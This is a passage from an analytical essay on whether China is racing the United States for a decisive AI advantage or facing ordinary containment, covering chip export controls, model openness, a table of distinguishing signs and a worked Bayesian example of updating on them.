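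Chinese labs also often publish their models, which is hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage, because a country that gives away its best models gives away most of its lead. China might still release weaker models to win users while hiding stronger ones, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be starting to keep their best models private. That change would be consistent with a secret race, but also with companies needing to show investors some revenue.

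### How China reads the chip controls

Beijing could read American chip controls as a bid for decisive advantage or as ordinary containment, in which a leading power tries to keep a rival's industry weaker for as long as possible. The Chinese officials who answered Amodei used the language of containment. The commerce ministry spoke of "hegemony" and, in reply to the American agencies' charges about distillation, of a "monopoly of the AI industry". Neither phrase implies that a few months could settle the contest. Liu's phrase "strategic infrastructure" is closer to the labs' view, but he was describing the consequences of others talking about AI this way.

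American policy in 2026 gave Beijing good reason to see containment as Washington's aim. Washington was allowing sales of the H200 chip to China, which it would have blocked if it planned to win through a short lead. It was also organising friendly countries into Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The initiative had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to Tanner and colleagues, and it is suited to a long rivalry because supply chains take years to rearrange.

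Anthropic's paper would support a more alarming interpretation. In it, Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it expects no finish line, but argues that more computing power produces better algorithms and then "a durable lead in AI itself". It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A Chinese planner who believed Amodei about takeoff would conclude that China's position was about to get worse just as AI became decisive. Under Jervis's spiral model, that planner might recommend a crash programme even if nobody in Washington wanted to dominate China.

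Beijing does not seem to have reached that conclusion, judging by its reluctance to buy H200s while sales were legal. Mythos may have changed this in cybersecurity, where it is easier to imagine a country using a lead of months. Anthropic quoted a Chinese analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

The American position also became less predictable in November. Ng reports that the Shenzhen summit took place amid friction over new American limits on AI chips. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had lobbied Trump for chip sales, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the truce. If Washington stopped sales of older chips as well as new ones, containment would still explain it, but the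 more alarming reading would become more plausible.

### Signs that would separate the readings

Some actions would make sense for a state that was racing to a decisive advantage and little sense for one that mainly wanted adoption:

| Sign | In a state-run race | China in 2026 | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of computing power | Officials pool chips for one project | Chips scattered, some training abroad, H200 imports held back | Concentrated in a few firms by private investment |
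| Secrecy | The best models and methods disappear from view | Many models free to download, though some labs keep their best private | Labs withhold some of their best models, occasionally at officials' request |
| Limits on staff | Researchers cannot travel, publish or change jobs freely | Some travel limits since 2025 | Anthropic's foreign staff briefly lost access to two models |
| Takeover of labs | Officials set research goals, replace managers or merge labs | No public sign | No public sign, though officials have restricted releases |

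Pooled computing power would be the most useful sign, because it is expensive and large data centres are hard to hide. Another sign would be a lab turning away paying customers to free chips for research. Alibaba would have no commercial reason to do that unless it expected something much more valuable.

Secrecy and staff restrictions are much weaker evidence, since both have ordinary explanations. A state takeover would be unmistakable if it became public, but it might come too late to serve as a warning. Analysts in Beijing may already see a partial takeover in the national security memorandum that Trump signed in June. Tanner and colleagues report that it proposes a reserve of private-sector AI experts and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. These measures give Washington more influence over the labs but not control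 of their research.

Suppose an American analyst initially sees a 10 per cent chance that China has a hidden AGI programme. The analyst thinks travel limits would be 90 per cent likely if the programme existed and 50 per cent likely if it did not, so learning of them raises the estimate to about 17 per cent. Scattered chips and delayed H200 imports seem 20 per cent likely with a programme and 80 per cent likely without one, so learning of these lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent.

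A colleague who expects deception might argue that a clever government would scatter some chips and refuse others for show. If that makes the behaviour 80 per cent likely with a hidden programme as well as without one, it no longer counts as evidence and the belief stays at 17 per cent. The colleague could explain away every other sign in the same way. Both analysts would do better to write down, before looking at the evidence, which signs they think a hidden programme could not fake without harming itself.
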